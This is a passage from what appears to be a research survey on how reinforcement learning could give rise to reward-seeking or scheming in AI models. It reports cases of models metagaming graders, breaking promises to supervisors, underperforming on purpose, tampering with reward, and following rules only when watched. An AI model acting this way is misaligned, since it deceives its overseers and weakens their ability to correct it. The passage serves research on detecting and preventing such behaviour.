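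A failed attempt keeps these points, unlike potential-based bonuses. The converse by Ng, Harada and Russell doesn't rule out the proof's result, because the proof assumes that perfect success is possible. But the proof doesn't cover how the reward ranks imperfect models. Suppose a full solution earns ten points. A model that always earns eight but never finishes would average more than one that solves the problem 70 percent of the time and otherwise earns nothing (8 points versus 7).

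Fu and colleagues use a language model as a judge to count the points in ordinary text. To check its scores, they give the model being trained longer and longer openings of the reference solution and measure how often it succeeds from each one. A good judge should give higher scores where success is more likely. Their chosen instructions for the judge produced a rank correlation of 0.856 between its scores and the success rate, compared with 0.768 for a standard grading prompt. This shows that partial credit tends to go with a better chance of finishing from that point, but not that training on the credit will make full solutions more common.

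The case for partial reward gets stronger as tasks get longer. Suppose a solution has n points, and the model reaches each one with probability p after reaching the previous ones. Fu and colleagues show that with outcome reward, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio shrinks like p^(n/2). With a single partial reward for the whole attempt, it shrinks only like 1/√n under some further conditions. The number of attempts needed for a clear signal grows with the inverse square of this ratio. For p = 0.8, going from 10 points to 40 multiplies that number by about 800 with outcome reward, but only by 4 with partial reward. Rewarding each segment separately can do better still, because the noise from one segment no longer affects the credit for the others.

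The researchers tested the method on artificial maths problems that require longer and longer chains of calculation. The table shows the percentage of these problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved after training on 400 million tokens.

| Training reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| outcome reward | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| correctness of each segment | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
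| points, one total per attempt | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| points, credited to each segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

On the shortest problems, outcome reward did slightly better than points for each segment. On the longer ones, outcome reward hardly improved on the base model, while points for each segment raised accuracy considerably. Rewarding segments for being logically correct did much worse, perhaps because a correct segment may not bring the model closer to the answer.

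The benefits were less clear on ordinary competition maths. The new method scored 37.9 percent on problems from the 2025 HMMT competition, where GRPO with outcome reward scored 35.4 percent. On problems from the 2025 AIME, it scored 53.5 percent and GRPO scored 56.0 percent. Outcome reward already works reasonably well when the model solves many problems, so partial credit helps less.

Fu and colleagues also trained on problems that the base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, almost never solved. The model solved them in 0.4 percent of attempts with an 8,000-token limit and in none with a 4,000-token limit. Progressive point matching did better on these problems than the strongest alternative, which puts the beginning of a reference solution in the prompt.

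When the researchers tested the trained models with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the model trained with a 4,000-token limit did better than the one trained with 8,000. The 8,000-token model had learned to guess an answer early and stop, which Fu and colleagues attribute to pressure to finish within the limit. A correct guess earns every point, including those for results the model never worked out. The 4,000-token model could not finish within its limit during training, so it could earn points only by making progress.

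## Can gradient descent build a goal that pays only once it is complete?

A grader can help a model learn to finish a proof by rewarding intermediate results. Nobody writes a reward for the intermediate stages of scheming, so if training ever produces a model that schemes, those stages must either be rewarded for some other reason or form without help from the reward. Some researchers conclude that scheming is very unlikely. Others reply that this argument rules out only one way scheming could arise.

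### Why the parts look useless alone

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimates a 25 percent chance that a model will scheme if it pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than humans, and if its developers used standard methods to train it on long, varied, real-world tasks.

Such a model would need situational awareness and a goal that reaches beyond the episode, and it would have to conclude that performing well now serves that goal later. An episode here is the period over which training pushes the model to get good results, often a single attempt.

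Suppose developers reward a model for following instructions, but early training has given it the goal of collecting gold coins, so it sometimes grabs coins when it should be working. If it learns how training works but its goal covers only today's coins, it has no reason to stop. If its goal includes coins it could collect years from now but it hasn't learned that it is in training, it doesn't connect obedience with future coins, so it doesn't stop either. Even with both the knowledge and the long-term goal, it leaves the coins alone and earns full reward only once it works out that obeying now would protect the goal from correction.

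That conclusion might also be false. Carlsmith points out that training may keep changing a model's goals while it plays along, and that the model's chance of gaining power later may be too small to justify the effort.

### When each part needs the other

Critics of the scheming hypothesis have put this argument in terms of partial derivatives, the separate slopes that make up the gradient. If a model lacks either situational awareness or a long-term goal, a small step toward the other produces no scheming, so the slope for each trait points toward scheming only if the other is already there.

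The critics also expect a slightly longer-term goal to hurt performance before it is fully formed, because it competes with the task at hand. Training on text doesn't reward such a goal, since the loss scores each prediction separately and making a worse prediction now brings no benefit later.

A small formula shows what the argument depends on. Let s be the strength of the model's situational awareness and g the strength of its long-term goal, neither of which can fall below zero. Suppose the reward is

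J = as − cg + bsg,

where a is what awareness is worth by itself, c is what the goal costs by itself, and b is what they add together by making the model play along. The slopes are

slope for awareness = a + bg

slope for the goal = bs − c.

If a and c are both zero, this is the saddle of J = uv, and training from small random weights will eventually escape it. Escape is harder if the goal lowers performance on its own (c > 0), because training pushes a weak goal back to zero whenever s is below c/b. With b = 1 and c = 0.2, the slope for the goal is −0.2 when the model has no awareness (s = 0).

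But if awareness is useful by itself, it grows whether or not the goal exists. As it grows, the slope for the goal in the same example reaches zero at s = 0.2 and rises to +0.6 at s = 0.8. The partial-derivative argument therefore works only if awareness is nearly worthless without a long-term goal. The formula also assumes that a weak goal brings some of the benefit of a strong one, which is much more doubtful.

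### Models that recognise tests

The critics argued that awareness would be unlikely to arise early, because most internet text contains nothing about a model's own situation, so knowing that it is in training would not help the model predict the next word. This premise has not held up well.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for differences in the internal activity of six public models between reading test questions and reading ordinary requests. They built a simple detector from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Given a real conversation and a question from an honesty test, the detector correctly distinguished them more than 70 percent of the time in every model when it read the most informative layer, compared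 with 50 percent by chance.

For two of the models, the developers had published copies from each stage of training. The difference was already present in the copies trained only on text, became clearer after supervised training on example answers, and then stayed about the same.

At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to the honesty test showed no sign that the model suspected a test. The detector's reading on a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal activity of four models toward the "evaluation" side, most of the models mentioned tests more often, so the internal difference can affect what a model writes.

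More capable models show clearer signs. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* is a 2025 study of the same question.

The study cites evidence that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests and often understood exactly what they were for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also cites work in which leading models, when asked, distinguished test transcripts from real ones at rates well above chance. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

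Scheming requires more than recognising a test. The detector may partly respond to the style of benchmark questions, and a model can notice that style without knowing how training would change its goals. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of tests has changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts, and in different directions, depending on the model.

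Still, awareness evidently doesn't need a long-term goal to support it. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is because internet text contains many descriptions of testing and monitoring, RL tasks contain many clues about how they work, and a model that reads those clues correctly tends to earn more reward. In the formula, a is above zero, so the claim that neither part can grow without the other is false for awareness, though it may still be true for the goal.

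### Stretching a short-term goal

In one proposed route to scheming, training gives the model a long-term goal because a schemer would score better. Carlsmith calls this the "nearest max-reward goal" story in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a section of the same report. In this story, the model already has a goal that earns less than full reward by the time it understands its situation. Training then makes whatever small change raises the reward most, and that change might turn the model into a schemer.

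Carlsmith takes an example from the researcher Evan Hubinger, in which SGD changes a model's goal from gold coins in the current episode to gold coins over all time. SGD has to reach the new goal through tiny changes to the weights, each of which raises the reward, even though removing a restriction looks like one simple change.

Suppose SGD starts to build such a goal by gradually lengthening the model's time horizon, H. The model can collect coins freely only after 1,000 more tasks, and each coin it leaves alone now will bring an expected 100 coins then. It values a coin n tasks away at e^(−n/H). Its choices are slightly random, so it leaves a coin alone with probability σ(5 × (present value of the later coins − 1)), where σ is the logistic function.

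| Horizon, in tasks | Present value of the later coins | Chance of playing along |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10^−42 × 4 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.7% |
| 200 | 0.67 | 16% |
| 217 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 500 | 13.5 | almost 100% |

Lengthening the model's horizon from 10 to 100 tasks barely changes its behaviour. If the longer horizon makes the model even slightly worse at its current task, training will shorten it again. The chance that the model plays along with training changes continuously with the horizon, but nearly all of the change happens within a narrow range of horizons that training does not push the model toward.

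The result depends on the direction the weights move. Suppose instead that the network already represents both "coins in this episode" and "coins over all time", and that a single weight w sets how much the second counts. The later coins are worth 100w, so playing along breaks even at w = 0.01. Raising w from 0 to just 0.001 increases the chance of playing along from 0.7 to 1.1 percent, so there is a useful slope from the start. At w = 0.02, the chance is 99 percent.

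This is a concrete version of the reply that a network with billions of weights may have a path that isn't obvious. Carlsmith doesn't rule out such a path, but calls incrementalism "a relatively strong objection" to stories in which training creates the goal because it leads to scheming. The second direction exists only if the model can already represent the long-term goal, plan for it and connect it with training. Carlsmith notes that SGD's task is even harder if it also has to build the machinery for that reasoning. The slope at w = 0 also depends on the model sometimes choosing at random. If the model almost always took its best option, a small increase in w would change almost nothing.

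Even if gradient descent had a usable slope toward a schemer's goal, that goal would have to be easier to reach than any other goal that earns full reward. It might be, because so many long-term goals would motivate scheming that one of them is probably close to whatever the model wants now. But earlier training has also brought the model close to the intended goal. In Carlsmith's example, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, and it learns to collect round gold things. Narrowing that goal to gold coins seems at least as easy as extending it to round gold things over all of time, and it removes the error without scheming.

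### Goals that form first

The argument from incrementalism is much weaker if the long-term goal arises for reasons unrelated to scheming, because then no stage has to be rewarded for its contribution to scheming. In this version, which Carlsmith considers a real concern, the model picks up a proxy goal that correlates with good scores and happens to be ambitious and extend beyond the episode. Once the model also understands its situation, the goal gives it a reason to behave in the ways training rewards.

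The argument is weakest in explaining why the goal would extend beyond a single episode. Curiosity and a desire for power may help in many episodes, but training then rewards pursuing them within each episode, not afterwards. Developers can also penalise a model for seeking power, and a model that isn't yet feigning compliance will seek power openly and be corrected.

On the other hand, a model doesn't necessarily start with a short-term goal. Training gives no feedback on goals for what happens after an episode ends, so nothing in it obviously teaches the model to treat the end of the episode as special. "Get coins" and "get coins before this episode ends" may lead to the same actions during training. If so, gradient descent favors neither goal, and the outcome depends on which one the network can represent more easily. Some developers also deliberately aim for long-term concerns. Carlsmith's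 example is training models to refuse help with bomb-making even if the bombs wouldn't go off for decades.

Critics of the scheming hypothesis also argue that it matters whether a model's understanding of its task or its goals develop first. Suppose a model is supposed to follow instructions within ethical limits, and it gets some of those limits wrong. If its goal is to do the task as it understands it, it has nothing to hide. Its mistakes lower its reward, so training corrects its understanding, and the goal improves too. If its goal is to make paperclips, it can use the same imperfect understanding to pretend to have the intended goal. Training will then improve its understanding without changing the goal. The critics expect understanding to come first, which is the safer order, because a model trained on text understands instructions and ethics before RL gives it any strong goals.

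That expectation is reasonable, but it may not hold. A model can represent its developers' goals without having those goals itself, just as it can represent the aims of a character in a novel. The reward also reflects the graders' mistakes, so the idea that best fits the reward may not be the intended one.

Before a model understands its situation, developers can search for tasks on which a proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different actions, and use them to correct the model. Once the model can pretend to have the intended goal, those tasks no longer reveal the difference. Carlsmith warned in 2023 that a capable model trained on text might already be close to situational awareness, leaving little time to correct it. The findings of Heidari and colleagues on awareness make that more likely. But training on text also teaches the model what its developers want, so early awareness doesn't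 by itself produce the dangerous order.

To test what happens when the parts are already in place, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues gave a model several traits separately, including a goal of helping as many people as possible over time and knowledge of how oversight works, but no examples of scheming. They then used RL to reward the model for good work and for following company rules that limited its help to some users. Every training attempt was monitored, so following the rules only when watched earned the same reward as always following them. RL still made the model much more likely to follow them only when watched. A comparison model without the full set of traits mostly did not develop this behaviour.

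The experiment supports the claim that the last step needs no special reward once the other parts exist. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce those parts together, since the researchers chose and implanted them.

### Manipulators that get caught

Another argument from incremental change concerns the skill of deceiving people rather than the goal behind it. It responds to Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, which considers a powerful model trained with human feedback on many kinds of tasks. Such a model might score higher by manipulating its graders than by working honestly. According to the response, gradient descent could produce a skilled manipulator only by first producing an unskilled one, and if the unskilled one scores worse than an honest model, training will move away from manipulation before the skill develops.

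Suppose honest work earns 0.7 on average, successful manipulation earns 1, and getting caught earns −K. Manipulation that succeeds with probability m then earns m − (1 − m)K on average. It beats honesty only when

m > (0.7 + K)/(1 + K).

| Reward when caught | Success rate at which manipulation starts to pay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| −1 | 85% |
| −9 | 97% |

Below these rates, attempts at manipulation make further attempts less likely on average. Developers can widen the gap by setting traps or by having careful graders check some answers at random. By the time the model is skilled enough for manipulation to increase its reward, it may try manipulation so rarely that RL never reinforces it. Similarly, in the puzzle world, RL often reduced use of the hammer even though it was the better tool.

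This argument depends on skill changing continuously as the weights change. Even if it does, skill may improve so quickly that developers have little time to respond. One language model's ability to continue a repeated sequence jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, and a model that learned to manipulate as quickly might receive few penalties while it was still clumsy. A model can also improve without any change in its weights, by keeping notes or learning from its prompt.

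The more serious objection is that a model can have a skill without using it. Suppose a model already plans how to get the most reward. It considers deceiving a grader, estimates a 60 percent chance of success, and decides against it because getting caught earns −1. It does the work honestly and receives no penalty. That work teaches it to understand people's misconceptions and explain things persuasively. Once these skills raise its estimate above 85 percent, it starts to deceive. Its behaviour changes suddenly even though its skills grew gradually, and training never had to reward a clumsy attempt at deception.

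The argument therefore works better against habitual manipulation than against planned manipulation. A planner must already want reward, or something that reward would help it get, and it must judge its own abilities well. If it overestimates them, it gets caught and training can correct it. If the model writes out its reasoning, or if developers can read its internal activity, they might also be able to detect when it rejects deception only because the deception would fail.

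### Does the path matter at all?

All these arguments hold only if the order of the changes affects where training ends up. If SGD reliably reaches the kind of model it is most biased towards, obstacles along the way only delay that result.

Having many weights doesn't guarantee that gradient descent can build a goal that is useful only once complete. On sparse parity, even wide networks spend a long time on the plateau. A larger network has more slopes at each step, but the signal stays faint if the data provide only a faint one. *kh's shortform*, a post about how networks learn, claims more broadly that gradient descent does not find the best possible weights, and that different runs reach similar losses because many small random effects average out.

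Experiments by Mingard and colleagues suggest that gradient descent can build a goal that improves the training score only once it is complete. They trained small classifiers many times and recorded how often each pattern of answers to a set of test examples came up. These frequencies largely matched estimates of how often each pattern would come up if someone drew weights at random and kept only those that fit the training data. If training large models worked like this, the chance of getting a schemer would depend on what share of the weights with good training scores belong to schemers, and not on whether a half-formed schemer scored well.

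The result probably doesn't extend to RL. A classifier trains on the same examples whatever it has learned so far, whereas in RL the model's own attempts determine what it learns from next. In the puzzle world, drawing finished models at random and keeping the best scorers would have favoured the hammer, but most RL runs never learned when to switch to it because the base model switched too rarely.

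Even if the order in which goals formed didn't matter, training wouldn't necessarily favor schemers. Carlsmith describes two pressures that could eventually outweigh that order. A schemer can have a simpler goal, because so many different goals would motivate it to perform well. But it also has to work out why it should perform well and watch for a chance to stop, which could lower its score. Carlsmith guesses that this extra reasoning hurts a schemer more than a simpler goal helps it, and suggests that developers could increase the disadvantage by putting models under more time pressure.

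## Which motives does reinforcement learning strengthen along the way?

Scheming is hard for reinforcement learning to strengthen gradually because most of its parts earn no reward on their own. Simpler motives, such as wanting code to pass the tests or wanting to please the grader, may earn a model some extra reward even while the motive is weak and the model is clumsy at acting on it.

### Selection by results

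In 2025, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioral selection model, a simple account of how RL acts on motives. It treats a trained model as a mixture of thought patterns that compete for influence over its actions. A pattern can be as narrow as closing every open bracket or as broad as wanting a high score. The grader scores only the attempts, but each update strengthens whatever in the model produced the better ones. A pattern therefore gains influence when the actions it causes lead training to reinforce it.

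This does not imply that the model ends up wanting reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) credits Alex Turner with the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without having any concept of reward. Turner's slogan is that reward is not the optimization target. On this view, reward shapes habits. A model that earns reward for working code may pick up the habit of checking what happens when the input is empty. Training strengthens the habit because it leads to reward, but the habit involves no thought of a grader. In the extreme case, a model could memorise a good action for every training task.

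Both accounts describe the same mechanism, and the open question is which patterns it favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of motivation that could all score about as well as possible in training:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that being selected would help them get later, such as long-term power.
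- Kludges are bundles of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour.

Turner's habits would form a kludge, a bundle of motives rather than a single goal. Different kinds of motives lead to about the same behaviour in training, so reward alone can't determine which kind emerges. Redwood Research suggests that a single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage over a bundle, because more situations reinforce it. A schemer also has such a goal, but if the model never uses the extra reasoning that scheming requires during training, that reasoning may fade and leave a fitness-seeker.

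### When a rare motive wins

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay by one of the researchers behind a 2025 study of training against scheming, turns this idea into equations. It sorts attempts into those in which the model reasons about reward and acts on that reasoning, and all the others. In any one environment (a type of training task with its own grader), let

- p be the chance that an attempt is reward-seeking
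- s be the average reward of the reward-seeking attempts
- h be the average reward of the other attempts, which the essay calls the local skill.

The expected reward is then

J = ps + (1 − p)h.

As in the earlier two-part example, each of the three quantities is a sigmoid of its own adjustable parameter. The slopes of J are

push on reward-seeking = p(1 − p)(s − h)

push on the reward-seeking skill = p × s(1 − s)

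push on the local skill = (1 − p) × h(1 − h).

Reward-seeking becomes more common when the skill gap, s − h, is positive and less common when it is negative. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model practises it, which puts a rare motive at a disadvantage. The essay also multiplies the push on each skill by a constant called its learnability, so that one skill can be easier to improve than the other.

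Suppose 1 percent of attempts are reward-seeking and earn an average reward of 0.5, while the others average 0.3. With a learning rate of 1 and both learnabilities set to 1, a single update does the following.

| Quantity | Before | Push | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| chance of reward-seeking | 1% | 0.002 | 1.002% |
| reward-seeking skill | 0.500 | 0.0025 | 0.501 |
| local skill | 0.300 | 0.208 | 0.345 |

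Reward-seeking became more likely because it was the better approach. But the local skill got almost all the practice and closed nearly a quarter of the gap between them in one step. If training continues in very small steps, the local skill catches up after about 3.7 units of time. The chance of reward-seeking peaks at 1.004 percent and then falls.

Training in many environments can reverse this result. Thinking about graders may be useful in all of them, so practice in one can carry over to the rest, which the essay calls transfer. A local skill, such as a trick for parsing dates, helps in only a few. In the extreme case, the habit of reward-seeking and the skill at it transfer completely, while local skills do not transfer at all. If N environments all start from the values above, the pushes on reward-seeking and its skill become N times as large, and the push on each local skill stays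 the same.

| Environments | What happens to reward-seeking |
|---|---|
| 1 | peaks at 1.004%, then falls |
| 10 | peaks at 1.04%, then falls |
| 100 | passes 50% after about 4 units of time, then approaches 100% |

The early benefit is the same in every row. With 100 environments, reward-seeking spreads before the local skills catch up. Splitting a fixed number of attempts among the environments takes longer but gives the same outcomes, because they depend on how fast the shared skill improves relative to the local ones.

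In this extreme case, a motive that starts out ten times as rare needs about ten times as many environments to win. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in its own examples, where the boundary between winning and losing is close to a straight line with both quantities on logarithmic scales. The pattern also held in simulations with varied environments, as long as reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

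Reward-seeking can win even without a positive skill gap at the start, if the model gets better at it quickly enough to overtake the local skill. But the equations use exact averages, whereas in real RL a motive may be too rare to spread, as the hammer was in most runs of the puzzle world.

### Objections to the model

One reader of the essay wanted to add a penalty for reward-seeking, since it might only draw on the local skill. Knowing that a grader measures speed, for example, doesn't make anyone able to write fast code. If reward-seeking attempts earn h minus a small penalty k, the push on reward-seeking becomes −k × p(1 − p), which is always negative, so more environments make the motive disappear faster. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that fully separate skills are probably unrealistic, but it expects a more realistic link between them to favour reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking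 attempt could use everything the model has learned and add knowledge of the grader. Which view is right depends on whether that knowledge raises the reward by more than the penalty lowers it.

The same reader pointed out that ordinary abilities such as arithmetic are also useful in many environments, so transfer does not distinguish them from reward-seeking. If local skills transferred as completely as reward-seeking, all three pushes would grow by the same factor, and 100 environments would give the same outcome as one. The claim that varied training favours reward-seeking therefore assumes that thoughts about graders transfer better than whatever else the model learns.

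Another reader, who found the model useful, suggested that situation-specific drives might bring the best strategies to mind more easily than the abstract thought of reward would. That would make the local skills easier to learn.

Commenters also disagreed about what the essay's model represents. The essay's author said that a reward-seeker could behave well outside training, for instance if it asks itself what a good grader would want. One reader argued that an AI could deceive its developers for the sake of some other goal without thinking about reward at all. One reply was that an AI that wants to protect its goals from RL has to reason about which behavior RL rewards, although one that only wants to avoid failing a safety test might not.

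No one has measured any of the quantities in the equations in a large training run. *Physics of RL* proposes starting with small language models in which researchers set the skill gap themselves, then checking whether reward-seeking spreads as predicted.

### Motives that earn the same reward

The skill gap is zero when two motives lead to the same actions in training. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from a group that studies the state of models before RL, shows that the outcome then depends on which motive was more common at the start. The model gives each motive a share of the attempts and updates the shares by the rule used earlier for half-right answers, in which the push is probability times advantage. For two motives that earn the same reward,

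growth rate of log(share A / share B) = (share A − share B) × (their reward − average reward).

When two motives earn the same reward, the more common one increases its lead for as long as some other attempts do worse. Suppose that a wish to help drives 6 percent of attempts and a wish for reward drives 4 percent, and that all of these attempts succeed. The remaining 90 percent have no useful motive and always fail. By the time 99 percent of attempts succeed, the wish to help drives 91.5 percent of all attempts and the wish for reward drives 7.5 percent. The wish to help began with 1.5 times the share of the wish for reward and now has about 12 times its share. If the starting shares had been swapped, the wish for reward would have gained the same lead, and the training scores would have looked the same.

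Chance can also determine which motive is strengthened. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with equal shares of each motive ended with very different shares, depending on which motive happened to appear in the first few samples. Larger batches and lower learning rates reduced these differences.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that the more common of two equally good patterns keeps increasing its lead if the patterns stay fixed and training uses exact gradients. To show how much this kind of selection can hide, they trained Gemma 3 1B, a small public model, on multiple-choice answers from two invented characters. Alice answers questions marked "A" and refuses those marked "B", while Bob does the reverse. Apart from these marks, the questions are the same. Afterward, the model answered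 as each character about half the time.

RL then rewarded correct answers to questions marked "A". The reward did not depend on the name, but the model soon answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on "A" questions rose from 40 to 63 percent, while its accuracy on "B" questions fell from 40 percent to zero. The model still had the knowledge to answer "B" questions, because they were identical to the "A" questions apart from the mark, but RL had strengthened the Alice character, including her refusals to answer "B" questions. The same happened with three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

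The researchers put both characters in the model, so the experiment doesn't show how such patterns arise. It does show that RL can spread a trait without rewarding it, as long as the trait occurs together with something that is rewarded. In another version, the characters' behavior depended on the year in which a task was set. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's performance on those tasks but left it underperforming on tasks from 2026 and 2027.

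Geodesic also looked at motives that earn different rewards. In its example, honest work earns 0.8 on average because some tasks are too hard, while cheating always earns 1. If 30 percent of attempts are honest, 1 percent cheat and the rest fail, the average reward is 0.25. The push on each motive is its share of attempts multiplied by how far its reward exceeds that average. This gives 0.3 × 0.55, or 0.165, for honest work and 0.01 × 0.75, or 0.0075, for cheating. Honest work therefore becomes dominant first and delays the growth of cheating. Half credit can create the same trap, but here the delay is welcome. In this model, however, enough further training always leads to the motive that earns the most, which in this example is cheating.

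### Grader-reasoning during o3's training

The best record of a motive changing during RL comes from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. The 2025 study of training against scheming found that o3 sometimes remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI traced these remarks through copies of the model saved during capabilities-only RL, before any safety training.

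Over that stretch, the model went from saying it was in an alignment test in 2 percent of its attempts at such tests to saying so in 20.6 percent, although the RL had included no alignment tasks. On difficult engineering tasks the figure stayed at zero, so the model had not simply started calling everything an alignment test. On both kinds of task, the model did more of what the researchers call metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about grading or oversight beyond what the task describes, such as wondering whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer.

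In a task that gives the model an incentive to falsify a log, metagaming grew steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. The model also searched its working files for a grader more often.

A model's remarks are imperfect evidence of its motives, because it can act on beliefs it never writes down and ignore ones it does. Højmark and colleagues therefore tested whether beliefs about the grader changed what a model did. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. The researchers did not put these claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. They then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking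 a promise to a supervisor.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early copy already leaned slightly toward what the grader supposedly preferred, and by late in the run that supposed preference largely determined what the model did. Both versions of the documents made the early copy break fewer promises than it did without them, probably because all the documents are about honesty, so the exact percentages need some caution.

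A second experiment used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers as RL went on, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict only between users and developers, the results changed comparatively little. RL had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to stated preferences in general.

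Training probably rewarded an early, weak form of this motive, at least in part. The tendency was present early, grew during RL and showed up on engineering tasks like those the training probably used. But neither study compared the rewards of training attempts that mentioned graders with those of attempts that didn't. *Physics of RL* calls this difference in reward the skill gap. OpenAI reports that successful cheating stayed very rare throughout this part of training. So if thoughts about grading did raise reward, they must usually have done so by helping the model do what the tasks asked, for example by prompting it to meet requirements that a hidden test might check.

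The RL contained no alignment tasks, so as far as anyone can tell it did not reward the model for breaking promises to supervisors. The model broke them because it applied a motive it had learned elsewhere to a new situation.

Later training dealt with metagaming unevenly. The table compares the late RL copy with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Metagaming, late RL | Metagaming, released model |
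|---|---|---|
| impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |

On the log task, misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for its own sake or still acts on thoughts about oversight but no longer writes them down.

Models from other developers show similar signs. Højmark and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic that early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A Claude Mythos model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect one might look suspicious. These are single observations with no comparison over training, so they show that such reasoning occurs but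 not what strengthened it.

### When training rewards cheating

How motives spread is easier to see when training rewards cheating directly. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to versions of gpt-oss-120b, a public OpenAI model, that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Changing the original model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour toward the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average. In the versions trained to cheat, the shift was 86 points.

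These versions had no training on the tasks in the comparison. Their training had rewarded complete cheating, and they generalised from that to a wider readiness to follow a grader. The result also supports the method, since a measure of reward-seeking should be high for models trained to seek reward.

In the earlier paper *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that began with mild gaming, such as flattery, and moved on to more serious kinds. The researchers rewarded gaming at each stage, much as the self-copying programs were rewarded for the simpler functions that led to EQU. In a small share of later attempts, the models tampered with their own reward, although the earlier tasks had neither taught nor rewarded tampering.

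Ordinary training has no such series by design, but it may contain tasks with flawed graders. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat during RL on coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues summarise the result as an increase in misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. In such a case, training rewards only the cheating on code. The wider misconduct appears because the model has learned something more general than how to beat a particular test.

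A remedy called inoculation prompting gives further evidence for this explanation. Developers state in the training prompt that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable there, so a model that cheats is no longer disobeying its instructions. The rewards stay the same, yet less misalignment spreads to other situations. What the model learns from a reward evidently depends on how it understands the act that earned it. According to Højmark and colleagues, the remedy is only partial and can still lead to unwanted generalisation.

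By contrast, OpenAI ran some of the Anthropic study's tests on copies of o3 from the capabilities run and found no misaligned answers or reasoning of that kind. o3 had reasoned a great deal about graders but had rarely succeeded in cheating. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison proves little, but it fits the idea that rewarded cheating affects a model's other behavior differently than mere attention to the grader does.

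### Reasoning about what training will do

A reward-seeker cares about the current grade, but a scheming model also has to consider how the current attempt will change the model itself. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) reports such reasoning in a public language model. While reading transcripts of routine tests, Højmark and Newman noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that its answers might be used for training. It sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do.

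The researchers had not tried to provoke this, and the tasks did not mention training or future models. In their examples, the model seemed to protect goals it believed its developers shared. The researchers warn that the same reasoning could lead the model to behave well until training is over in order to keep goals its developers don't want.

Their best guess is that the habit developed out of metagaming and reward-seeking during RL. If so, it generalised from a motive that training did reward. Outcome reward depends on the current attempt, so reasoning about later versions of the model earns no extra reward unless it also improves the present answer. But a model that often reasons about what the grader will reward, and has learned that grades lead to updates, could easily start reasoning about what the update will do. The evidence for this history is thin. It comes from reading the finished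 model's transcripts, and Højmark and Newman argue that researchers need to study such reasoning during training instead.

### Telling fitness-seekers apart

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. That label covers motives with quite different consequences. A classic reward-seeker aims for a high reward in the current episode. Another kind of fitness-seeker aims to have each single action reinforced, whatever happens in the rest of the episode. An influence-seeker aims to keep shaping how the deployed model behaves and would give up reward to do so.

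When a model gets one reward at the end of an attempt, the first two motives lead to the same behaviour, so RL can favour one over the other only by strengthening whichever was more common. The two motives could lead to different behaviour later. A model whose motive concerns only one action at a time would struggle to take control of anything, since that would require many coordinated actions.

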